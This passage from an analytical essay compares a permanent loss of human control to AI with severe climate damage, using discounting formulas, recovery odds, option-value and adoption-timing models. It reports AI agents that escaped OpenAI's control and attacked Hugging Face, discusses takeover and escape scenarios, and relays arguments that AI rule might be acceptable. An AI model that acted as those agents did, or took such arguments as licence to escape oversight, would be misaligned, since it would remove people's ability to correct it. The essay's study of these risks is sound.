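| After two years | 10% |
| After three years | 5% |

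People would probably notice a violent takeover at once. If AI took power secretly, or if people handed it over gradually, they might waste the years when they had the best chance of regaining control.

### Which losses could people reverse?

People can probably reverse a loss of control if they still own the computers, can see what the AI is doing and can manage without it. OpenAI's loss of control in July met these conditions. People might also recover from a larger loss, in which copies of an AI system had spread to computers around the world. Veiga reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. People might then have to disconnect or replace a large share of the world's computers. The cost would be enormous, but they could attempt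 it as long as they still ran the power stations and factories.

A gradual loss of control also looks recoverable at first, but less so as people come to rely on AI for food, money and defence. If a small group then used an automated army to rule everyone else, recovery would depend mostly on the group splitting or changing its mind. Rulers have done both before, so recovery would be possible, but people outside the group could do little to make it more likely.

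People seem least likely to regain control if AI far more capable than they are controls industry and weapons and wants to keep them. The AI could prepare for a rebellion better than the rebels could, so the main hope would be that the AI, or a rival to it, chose to return power. Nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely that is, and people would be relying on the AI's goodwill instead of their own ability to change course.

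## How much larger does permanence make the loss?

People might never regain control from AI far more capable than they are, while later generations could repair part of the damage from severe warming. We can compare these losses by estimating the yearly shortfall, or how much worse a year would be than the same year without the damage. The total loss depends on the size of the shortfall and how many years it lasts.

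L is the yearly shortfall, which lasts until people recover, and q is the chance that they recover in any given year. Later years may also count for less, and the discount rate r is the yearly rate at which they lose weight. (In the three-state chain, r stood for recovery and each step was a decade. Here every rate is per year.) A yearly chance that everything ends for some unrelated reason has the same effect as a discount rate, because after that point people would have had nothing left to lose anyway. So r can stand for either of these or their sum.

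After t years, the shortfall counts on average for L × e^(−(r + q)t). Adding up all future years gives:

Total loss = L ÷ (r + q)

Dividing by a yearly rate is the same as multiplying by a number of years. If r + q is 4% a year, the total equals 25 years of the full shortfall, and at 0.1% it equals 1,000 years. For a permanent loss, q is zero and the total is L ÷ r.

### The same yearly harm, with and without recovery

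To isolate the effect of permanence, let L be 1 for both climate and AI. Suppose 90% of the climate shortfall recovers at 1% a year, and the other 10%, such as extinct species and drowned homelands, never recovers. Suppose also that people never recover from the AI loss. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

At a discount rate of 3%, the recoverable part of the climate loss is 0.9 ÷ 0.04 = 22.5 and the permanent part is 0.1 ÷ 0.03 = 3.3, for a total of about 26. The AI loss is 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33. The table shows the same calculation for other discount rates. In the last column, people have a 0.1% chance per year of recovering from the AI loss.

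| Discount rate | Climate total | Permanent part of climate total | AI total, no recovery | AI ÷ climate | AI total, 0.1% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26 | 3 | 33 | 1.3 | 32 |
| 1% | 55 | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 182 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 1,089 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 909 |

At a 3% discount rate, permanence adds little to the loss. A shortfall a hundred years from now counts for about a twentieth of the same shortfall today, so most of the discounted loss occurs before the climate has had much time to recover.

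At a discount rate of 0.1%, the permanent tenth of the climate shortfall makes up more than half of the climate total. However low the rate goes, the AI total never exceeds ten times the climate total, because a tenth of the climate loss lasts as long as the AI loss. That limit would be 100 times if only 1% of the climate shortfall were permanent, and about 3 times if 30% were. The evidence on seas, species and lost homelands doesn't settle which share is right, partly because people disagree about how much a lost species or homeland is worth each year.

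A small chance of recovering from the AI loss changes the results even more. At a discount rate of 0.1%, a recovery chance of 0.1% a year cuts the AI total in half. At a discount rate of 0.01%, the same recovery chance cuts the total from 10,000 to 909, which is less than the climate total. Someone who cares a lot about the distant future therefore has to be very sure that people would never regain control before ranking the AI loss higher on grounds of permanence. There is too little evidence on recovery to distinguish a chance of 0.1% a year from zero.

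Comparing the two risks requires multiplying each total by its probability. At a discount rate of 0.1%, a permanent loss of control matters as much as severe warming if it is about 18% as likely (182 ÷ 1,000). If severe warming had a 50% chance, the break-even chance of a permanent loss of control would therefore be 9%. That break-even chance would rise to 39% at a discount rate of 3%, or to 18% at a discount rate of 0.1% with a 0.1% recovery chance.

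The most artificial assumption here is that the yearly shortfalls are equal. If AI killed everyone, people would lose everything they would otherwise have had each year, while a hot world with billions of fairly prosperous people would lose much less. If the AI shortfall is ten times as large, the break-even falls from 18% to 1.8%. But anyone who relies on that factor of ten is arguing from how bad each year would be, not from permanence.

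### Which discount rate should people use?

Discount rates of several percent a year are standard for climate harms, according to David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), a philosophy paper on the value of reducing existential risk. An economist who discounts climate damage at 3% but calls losing control to AI much worse because it is permanent is using a lower rate for AI. At 3%, permanence makes the AI loss less than a third larger.

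Not all the usual reasons for discounting apply here. The usual rate partly reflects an expectation that later people will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That is a poor reason to discount the losses of people whom AI has killed or dispossessed. The rate also includes pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Thorstad points out that many philosophers find this hard to justify.

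He suggests that people who oppose giving great weight to the far future could do without it. If the risk of extinction is high, people have good reason to discount later benefits, because there may be nobody around to enjoy them. The figure he uses for a pessimist, a 20% risk of extinction per century, supports a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. At that rate, the climate total is about 118 and the AI total is about 448, or 3.8 times as large.

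The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing this century, one of the gloomiest estimates by a prominent scientist. That is equivalent to 0.7% a year and gives a ratio of about 2. To justify a discount rate of 3%, the chance of everything ending would have to be 95% in each century. The danger of extinction is therefore a good reason to use some discount rate, but none of the usual estimates gives a rate high enough to make permanence unimportant.

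### Would a future run by AI be worse?

A permanent state could be a good one. For a loss of control, L is the value of a year under human direction minus the value of the same year under AI. If the two were equal, L and the total loss would both be zero, even though the change was permanent.

Some people who worry about the long term think that a future with some civilisation in it is better than an empty one, but that nobody can predict which civilisations would be better than others. In his essay for Forethought, William MacAskill expects civilisation to continue under AI, and argues that people who hold both views therefore have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover.

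MacAskill makes a similar argument about extinction. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements were on average as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first seemed, a figure he offers as an illustration.

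This reduction matters only to people who barely discount the future. Another species might need tens of millions of years to evolve, and at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, everything after the first 5,000 years makes up less than 1% of the total. The reduction also doesn't fully apply to AI that kills everyone, because the AI would already occupy the place that another species or aliens might have taken.

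The human future may also be less valuable than people tend to assume. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that, if it does, the future will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. He says these numbers are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving future as good as feasible would gain 72% (80% × 90%).

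That calculation assumes that the future after a misaligned takeover would be worth roughly nothing. But according to the same collection, a society run by AI could come close to the best feasible future if the AI systems found the right moral view and acted on it. If an AI-run future had a one in ten chance of being that good and was otherwise worthless, it would be worth about as much on average as MacAskill's human future, and L would be close to zero. If the chance were one in 20, L would be about half as large as if AI rule were certain to be worthless. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth.

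*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that people have been too quick to dismiss AI-run futures. It attributes this to the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Real AI systems might instead be conscious and have lives that go well for them. Doubt about whether they are conscious would lower the value of an AI-run future, but perhaps not by much. A 70% chance of consciousness would reduce that value by less than a third, and AI that cared more about others' welfare than most people do might offset the reduction.

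According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Paul Christiano, who now warns of a permanent loss of control, wrote in 2018 about the possibility that an unaligned AI could be morally valuable even by human standards. The two positions are compatible because he used "aligned" narrowly, to mean trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that doesn't try to do this could still have decent values, as a disobedient person can.

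A critic in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that how many beings exist in the future, and how they live, would probably depend mostly on what those in charge wanted rather than on what economic work required. The critic expected people who reflected deeply on this to become more altruistic. If so, it matters a great deal who does the reflecting. The critic conceded that none of these points made a clear and strong case against the value of unaligned AI.

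The human side of the comparison also includes futures in which a few people seize power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that future AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. People fall far short of their own standards, and he finds current models nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than people. But he accepts that future systems will get far more training in profitable work, and proportionally less in being helpful, honest and harmless, which could make them less nice.

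However, MacAskill thinks would-be dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A reader commenting on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* similarly argued that learning an AI has taken over is evidence that its values are worse than one would have expected. The reader also thought very bad values are easier to imagine in AI, because people know far less about what its values will be than about what other people's are.

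For example, suppose people's values average 0 and AI systems' values average 1 on a scale where higher is better. Both follow a bell curve, but the AI systems' values are three times as spread out (standard deviations of 1 and 3). If only the worst twentieth of each group ever seize power, the people who do so average about −2 and the AI systems about −5. The AI systems that take over are therefore worse than the people who do, even though AI is better on average. With equal spreads, the AI systems that take over would still be better than the people who do.

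Davidson's evidence about the character of AI comes from systems that developers trained to be pleasant and whose behaviour people can correct, so it is weak evidence about a system that has just overpowered everyone. It seems reasonable, then, to expect L to be positive, perhaps large, with some chance that it is small or negative. L could also exceed the whole value of the human future if AI filled the world with suffering.

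If we care mainly about people now living, permanence adds little to the loss. They could lose everything in a violent takeover, whatever the AI went on to build, but they would all have died within about a century anyway. The case for giving permanence great weight depends on caring about people, or other minds, who do not yet exist.

### Later events could cancel the difference

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a formula like L ÷ (r + q) from a different starting point. He examines the view that people should base their choices mainly on effects on the far future, and asks how long a difference made today would last before some other event wiped it out.

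If an effort saves civilisation from destruction, a later war might still destroy civilisation, after which the rescue makes no further difference. Or, if the effort had failed, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilisation, and the failure would have mattered less from then on. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events", the first negative and the second positive, and his r is the yearly rate of both together. In the formula here, the negative events belong in r and the positive ones in q.

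Tarsney tests this with a grant of $1 million. The money would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on public health in poor countries, or reduce the chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion if spent on preventing the end of civilisation. He gets the second figure by assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could reduce the risk by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys its proportional share of that work. He thinks the true effect is almost certainly larger.

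If people stay on Earth and civilisation keeps producing 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the second grant is worth 0.00012 ÷ r years of healthy life. It is worth more than the first only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event in 83 million years. Tarsney calls this requirement extremely demanding, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves may alone be higher than that. If we assume less cautiously that the money does 5,000 times as much good and the solar system holds 100 times as much value, the second grant is worth more as long as r is below about 0.006 a year.

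All of this assumes that each year has the same value. If people spread into space at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so more is at stake in each later year. Tarsney assumes that they start in a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Under his cautious estimate of what $1 million can do, the second grant is better if r is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years.

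Growth makes both permanence and the chance of recovery matter more. If the shortfall grows with the cube of time, the total loss is inversely proportional to the fourth power of r + q, the discount rate plus the chance of recovery. Adding a 0.1% chance of recovery to a 0.1% discount rate then divides the loss by 16, rather than by 2 as it would with a constant shortfall.

The shortfall could also shrink. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites projections in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20–30 billion more people are ever born. Each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the one before, a decline of roughly 0.7% a year. If the yearly loss is proportional to the number of people, this decline has the same effect as adding 0.7 percentage points to the discount rate. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.8% lowers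 the climate total to 63 and the AI total to 125, a ratio of 2. However, projections of birth rates over thousands of years are unreliable, and they would not apply to digital minds.

Thorstad also doubts that people would settle space as fast as Tarsney assumes. If each colony took a thousand years to fill up before anyone moved on to the next star, five light years away, settlement would advance at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The rate of nullifying events would then have to be nearly ten times lower for the second grant to be the better choice.

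Nobody knows the right value of r, and uncertainty about it tends to increase the weight given to the distant future. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected AI total from the earlier table is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the less likely rate. A known rate of about 0.09% would give the same total, even though the probability-weighted average of the two rates is about 0.9%.

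Tarsney finds the same pattern when he allows for uncertainty in his models. The case for acting on the far future becomes much stronger, but it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits. Some people accept this as the result of a careful calculation, while others take it as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong. Tarsney leaves the question open.

### How other dangers shrink the prize

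People who warn that AI could end humanity often think other technologies could too. Thorstad argues that this belief weakens the case for preventing any one catastrophe, because a world that escapes one danger may soon fall to another.

*High risk, low reward* takes its simplest model from Toby Ord. In this model, each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r) ÷ r. That is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

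Now suppose people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, removing it avoids a one-in-five chance of losing five centuries' worth of value (this century and the expected four after it), so the protection is worth one century. The protection is also worth one century if the risk is 0.1%, because it avoids a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand centuries' worth. A higher risk makes protection more useful now but shortens the future it protects, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

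The background risk includes a later AI takeover. A world that avoided a takeover this century might suffer one in the next, in which case the earlier success would have extended human control by about a hundred years rather than forever.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a study of biological threats by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk by 1% of its level. They assumed humanity would otherwise last a million years. In one of their models, saving a year of life costs $18–50. When Thorstad adds enough other dangers to bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100–20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

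These sums weaken the comparison with climate change less than they weaken the claim that preventing a permanent loss is worth an astronomical amount, because background risk also cuts short the permanent part of climate damage. At a background risk of 20% per century, the AI total in the earlier comparison is still 3.8 times the climate total. Thorstad's models cover only extinction, so applying them to people who survive under AI rule requires an extra assumption about how bad their lives would be.

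The answer changes if today's dangers are temporary. Ord and others think humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. In Thorstad's version, the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Length of the perilous period | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
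|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting the period of high risk to be short. People may grow wiser, but he sees nothing in present trends that would make them many times safer. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology creates most of the danger, and some safety technology is dangerous too. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

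He leaves aside the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, by helping people manage every other risk or by putting civilisation under a single authority. If safe AI would do that, losing control of AI would deprive people of a very long future, and permanence would matter about as much as those who stress it think.

But the same possibility can also count in favour of AI rule. Suppose people without such AI face a 20% risk per century, so that their future is worth about 450 years at full value. A much more stable AI regime might last the equivalent of 10,000 years. If each of those years were only a tenth as good as a human one, the AI future would be worth 1,000 full-value years, more than twice the human total. Many people would refuse to hand over the world on those terms, but they would need a reason other than the total value of the years, such as people's right to govern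 themselves.

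## What is the ability to correct mistakes worth when the future is uncertain?

People learn over time, but what they learn helps only if they can still change their decision. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Adding up yearly losses leaves this value out, because it treats the decision as if people make it once and then live with the result.

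Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD also credits the economist Claude Henry, who published a similar argument the same year.

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100. If people can reverse a bad outcome, with a total loss of only 2, adopting the technology now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 on average. If they can't reverse it, adopting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. They could also wait until they know whether the outcome would be good, and adopt the technology only if it would. If the delay reduces the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. So they should adopt now if they can reverse a bad outcome and wait if they can't.

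Someone who overlooked the chance to learn more would consider only the −12, reject the technology permanently and get a payoff of zero. The quasi-option value here is the 7.2 this person gives up.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting, though. The table repeats the calculation for smaller chances of a bad outcome.

| Chance of a bad outcome | Act now, reversible | Act now, irreversible | Wait and learn | Best choice if irreversible |
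|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.60 | −12.00 | 7.20 | Wait |
| 5% | 9.40 | 4.50 | 8.55 | Wait |
| 0.5% | 9.94 | 9.45 | 8.96 | Act now |

At a probability of 5%, acting now has a positive expected value, so someone who ignored the chance to learn would go ahead, but waiting is worth almost twice as much. Below about 1 in 101, the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes a reminder from the original 1974 paper that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility makes an action less attractive, but people still weigh its benefits against its drawbacks as usual.

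The top row also shows that the ability to correct mistakes is most valuable when people can't find out in advance which choices are mistakes. If they can learn the answer by waiting, being able to reverse the step is worth only 0.4 (7.6 instead of 7.2). If waiting would teach them nothing, their best alternative is to do without the technology, and being able to reverse the step is worth the full 7.6.

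### An option needs somebody to use it

In these calculations, the people who wait are still in charge when the information arrives. Someone who builds in a valley loses the option of keeping that valley wild but can still decide what to do with the next one. Climate damage mostly works like this. People who have lost the coral reefs can still choose what to do about forests, cities and energy.

Suppose people face ten separate decisions like the one above, each worth 7.2 to anyone who can wait and learn, or 72 in total. If warming closes off three of them, the other seven are still worth 50.4. If people permanently lose control to AI, they lose all 72 because they can no longer make any of the decisions, even if all ten technologies still exist and somebody finds out which are safe. A collapse that left every society permanently unable to act would have the same effect, whether warming or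 AI caused it.

However, the options may pass to the AI, or to the small group that commands it, rather than disappear. The size of people's loss therefore again depends partly on the rulers' values.

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguishes endurable disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones. He lists moderate global warming as endurable, but adds that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it had ever happened.

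That is true of the final error but not of the smaller ones that may come before it. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help people estimate the danger from large ones. OpenAI likewise tightened its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But small failures are a poor guide if a more capable system would behave differently once it had a real chance of taking power.

Two thinkers outside the AI debate have given more general reasons to protect the ability to correct mistakes. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that asking who should rule is less useful than asking how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), thinks people will always make mistakes and so must never destroy the means of correcting them.

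By this standard, permanent AI rule would be dangerous even if the AI governed well at first, because people could not remove it when it went wrong. The AI might be better than people at noticing its own errors, but it would correct only what it regarded as an error. Deutsch criticizes just as strongly the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe, because people need new knowledge to survive dangers they haven't foreseen. A permanent ban on advanced AI could therefore remove a means of correcting mistakes too.

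### Would later people choose well?

One objection is that later generations may use their options badly. They might learn that a technology is dangerous and build it anyway, because it is profitable or because a rival is building it.

Suppose, in the example, that later decision-makers always accept the technology if it is good but sometimes accept it when it is bad. If they accept it in a tenth of the bad cases, waiting is worth 5.4 instead of 7.2 (counting later gains and losses at 90%). If they accept it in a quarter, waiting is worth 2.7, and at 40% it is worth nothing. Above 40%, people today would do better to ban the technology permanently.

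A generation that distrusts its successors therefore has a reason to bind them, and might want to lock in its values for the same reason. Whether that is wise depends on how often people correct mistakes and how often they make new ones. If a generation is 60% sure that its values are good and locks them in, the world has a 60% chance of permanently good values and a 40% chance of permanently bad ones.

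Now suppose it leaves the choice open. Each later generation that inherits bad values has a 30% chance of correcting them, and each that inherits good values has a 10% chance of spoiling them. In the long run, the world has good values 75% of the time (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1)), so leaving the choice open is better on average. But if the two chances are swapped, the world has good values only 25% of the time, and locking values in would be better.

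Societies' values have changed for better and for worse. Many countries abolished slavery and later gave women the vote, but Germany went from democracy to Nazi rule in a few years. People who favor keeping choices open can reply that a generation's confidence in its values is a poor measure of how good they are, since slaveholders were often confident too. That makes a permanent decision riskier than it feels to the people making it, though it doesn't show that their grandchildren would choose better.

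### Waiting has permanent costs too

Irreversibility can also be a reason to do less about a danger. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions now. But a country that spends billions on equipment to cut emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined the tension between these two kinds of irreversibility.

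In the 1990s, the economists Alistair and David Ulph argued that irreversible warming need not justify lower emissions today. Past emissions limit people's choices only if they later want less carbon in the air than they can achieve by stopping all emissions. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) similarly finds that irreversible warming adds value to early action only if people might reach that limit. They now seem very likely to reach it, because even the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C that UNEP considers possible requires large-scale carbon removal.

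Saphores and Carr found that the answer also depends on how uncertain people are about the damage. When the uncertainty is small, the two kinds of irreversibility have opposing effects and there is no simple rule. When the uncertainty is large enough, people should cut emissions at once.

Delaying AI can lead to more deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them, but too late for anyone who dies while the world waits for safer AI.

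In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 more years, while failure would kill everyone at once. Building it immediately increases life expectancy if the chance of failure is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

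Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. He compares the gain in safety with the deaths during the delay. The table uses his formula with an initial risk of 50%, without discounting later years of life.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
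| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits make sense when research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

A launch with a 50% risk of killing everyone can be the best choice in these models only because they give no weight to future generations. Bostrom leaves the effects on those generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper did consider them, and that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. The models also leave out the possibility that people survive but lose control. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper that presents these models as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

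Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than a reader might expect from the 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly until the capability exists, then perhaps pausing before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

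When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a launch date in advance. This is quasi-option value again. It has the same weakness because, as he points out, the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Safeguards can be hard to remove

To stop everyone from building dangerous AI, a government might have to monitor many people and computers. Bostrom warns that this surveillance could push the world towards totalitarian rule. If a pause in AI development exempted military work, secret programmes might continue with less democratic oversight, which would make an AI-assisted coup more likely. A brief pause could also become a permanent ban.

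*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that a state with surveillance everywhere would probably do more harm than good, even if people knew that a civilisation-destroying technology was coming. Such a state could remain rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and might even start one to keep its position. Vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the danger without giving anyone so much power.

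A fairly small risk of this kind can cancel the benefit of waiting. In the original example, suppose the system that enforces the delay might become a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as the failed technology, a loss of 100. Waiting is then worth 7.2 without the tyranny and −100 with it, so its expected value falls to zero when the chance of tyranny reaches about 7%. People who favour a pause because AI might take permanent control therefore also need to consider who would run the pause.

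Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) raises the same problem with plans to slow AI by giving one country or project a secure lead. The leader would have time to be careful, but it might become powerful enough to rule everyone else. Forethought prefers versions that divide power, for example among several companies in the leading country or a coalition of democracies.

It also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than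 the United States to join.

Forethought thinks temporary rules would suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space. But an expiry date helps only if people can still enforce it. A government with a fully loyal automated army could ignore the date, so limits on its power would have to take effect before it had one.

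### How fast should AI spread while people are still learning?

People could start using AI where mistakes would do the least harm, instead of using it everywhere or not at all. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of how quickly adoption should happen.

In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology might turn out to have very harmful uses, which the economists call a disaster. Sectors using it would then want to switch back, but some would be unable to. For instance, a school system might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after discovering that they harmed learning.

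Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Each quiet year makes one less likely, and people learn this simply by waiting, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. A planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector adopt it when:

extra output per year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × total loss if stuck

In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. Each sector that adopts the technology at the start therefore runs a yearly risk of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of a lasting loss. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology, depending on the sector.

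The table uses their equations to show how many sectors should have adopted the technology after various periods without a disaster. The old technology's productivity grows by 2% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using AI if it grows 0.6 points faster | Sectors using AI if it grows 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
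| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. It should also usually be slower when the technology improves faster, which seems counterintuitive. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that with faster growth, most of the benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

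In this model, the only reason to delay is that some sectors can't switch back. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side of the rule would be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one.

Private companies would adopt AI too fast because they don't bear all the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from spreading disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve matters by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting companies in other sectors choose freely.

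The model's planner survives every disaster and keeps making decisions for the sectors that can still switch. The model therefore fits an economy stuck with a harmful technology better than it fits a loss of human control. If a disaster could also remove the planner, the loss would be larger and the case for caution would be stronger.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms while waiting to adopt it. He calls such learning "lab learning" because it requires no real use of the technology. But laboratory tests may not show how students will respond to AI in schools, or how a new social media algorithm will affect a whole society. If people can discover such harms only by using AI, delaying adoption also delays the discovery.

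Gans compares the two kinds of learning in a model with two periods. Suppose AI has a 35% chance of being harmful. It yields a gain of 10 per period if it is harmless and a loss of 20 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. On average, using AI for one period loses 0.5, so people who couldn't learn would never use it.

But if they use AI everywhere in the first period, they find out for certain whether it is harmful. With partial use, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The table gives the value of each policy over both periods.

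| Policy in the first period | Can people stop using AI later? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI everywhere | Yes | 5.35 |
| Use AI everywhere | No | −0.95 |
| Use AI in 46% of the economy | No | 0.88 |
| Wait for a perfect laboratory test | Not needed | 5.85 |

If people can stop using AI later, they should accept a small expected loss now to find out whether it is safe. If they can't stop, a partial trial is better than never using AI, because what they learn may let them expand its use later. A perfect laboratory test would be better than either approach, but they may not have one.

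When adoption is irreversible and people already expect AI to do more good than harm, the chance to learn makes them more cautious in Gans's model, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's. Gans therefore doesn't conclude that faster adoption is always better. He also recommends funding a variety of AI designs so that people have an alternative if the most popular one proves harmful.

Fisher and Hanemann identified the same disagreement in 1985, in a dispute about land and oil. Companies may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off a coast, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second case was more common in environmental decisions. They also pointed out that even when learning requires development, a little may be enough.

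AI doesn't fully fit either case. Researchers can test a system before releasing it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Gans is concerned mainly with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which tend to grow as more people use AI. The harm from a takeover might not. Using a dangerous system in only 46% of the economy would not limit the damage to 46%, because one escaped copy might be enough to take over. There might then be nobody left to use what the trial had revealed.

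## Does permanence put AI risk in a different category from climate risk?

A disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it can seem different in kind from climate damage, whatever the size of either loss. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls losing control of AI "irreversible in a stronger sense than even severe climate change". Chatonsky, who invests in Australian AI companies, doesn't explain what the stronger sense is.

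People who call a permanent loss "worse in kind" might mean that no amount of recoverable damage could outweigh it. They might mean that decisions about it should follow a special rule, instead of multiplying the loss by its probability. Or they might mean that it destroys something, such as self-government, that no measure of welfare includes. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

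### Could recoverable damage ever outweigh a permanent loss?

Suppose a government can either prevent a famine that would kill a billion people or reduce the chance of permanently losing control to AI by one in a trillion. If preventing permanent losses has absolute priority, the government must reduce the AI risk and let the famine happen.

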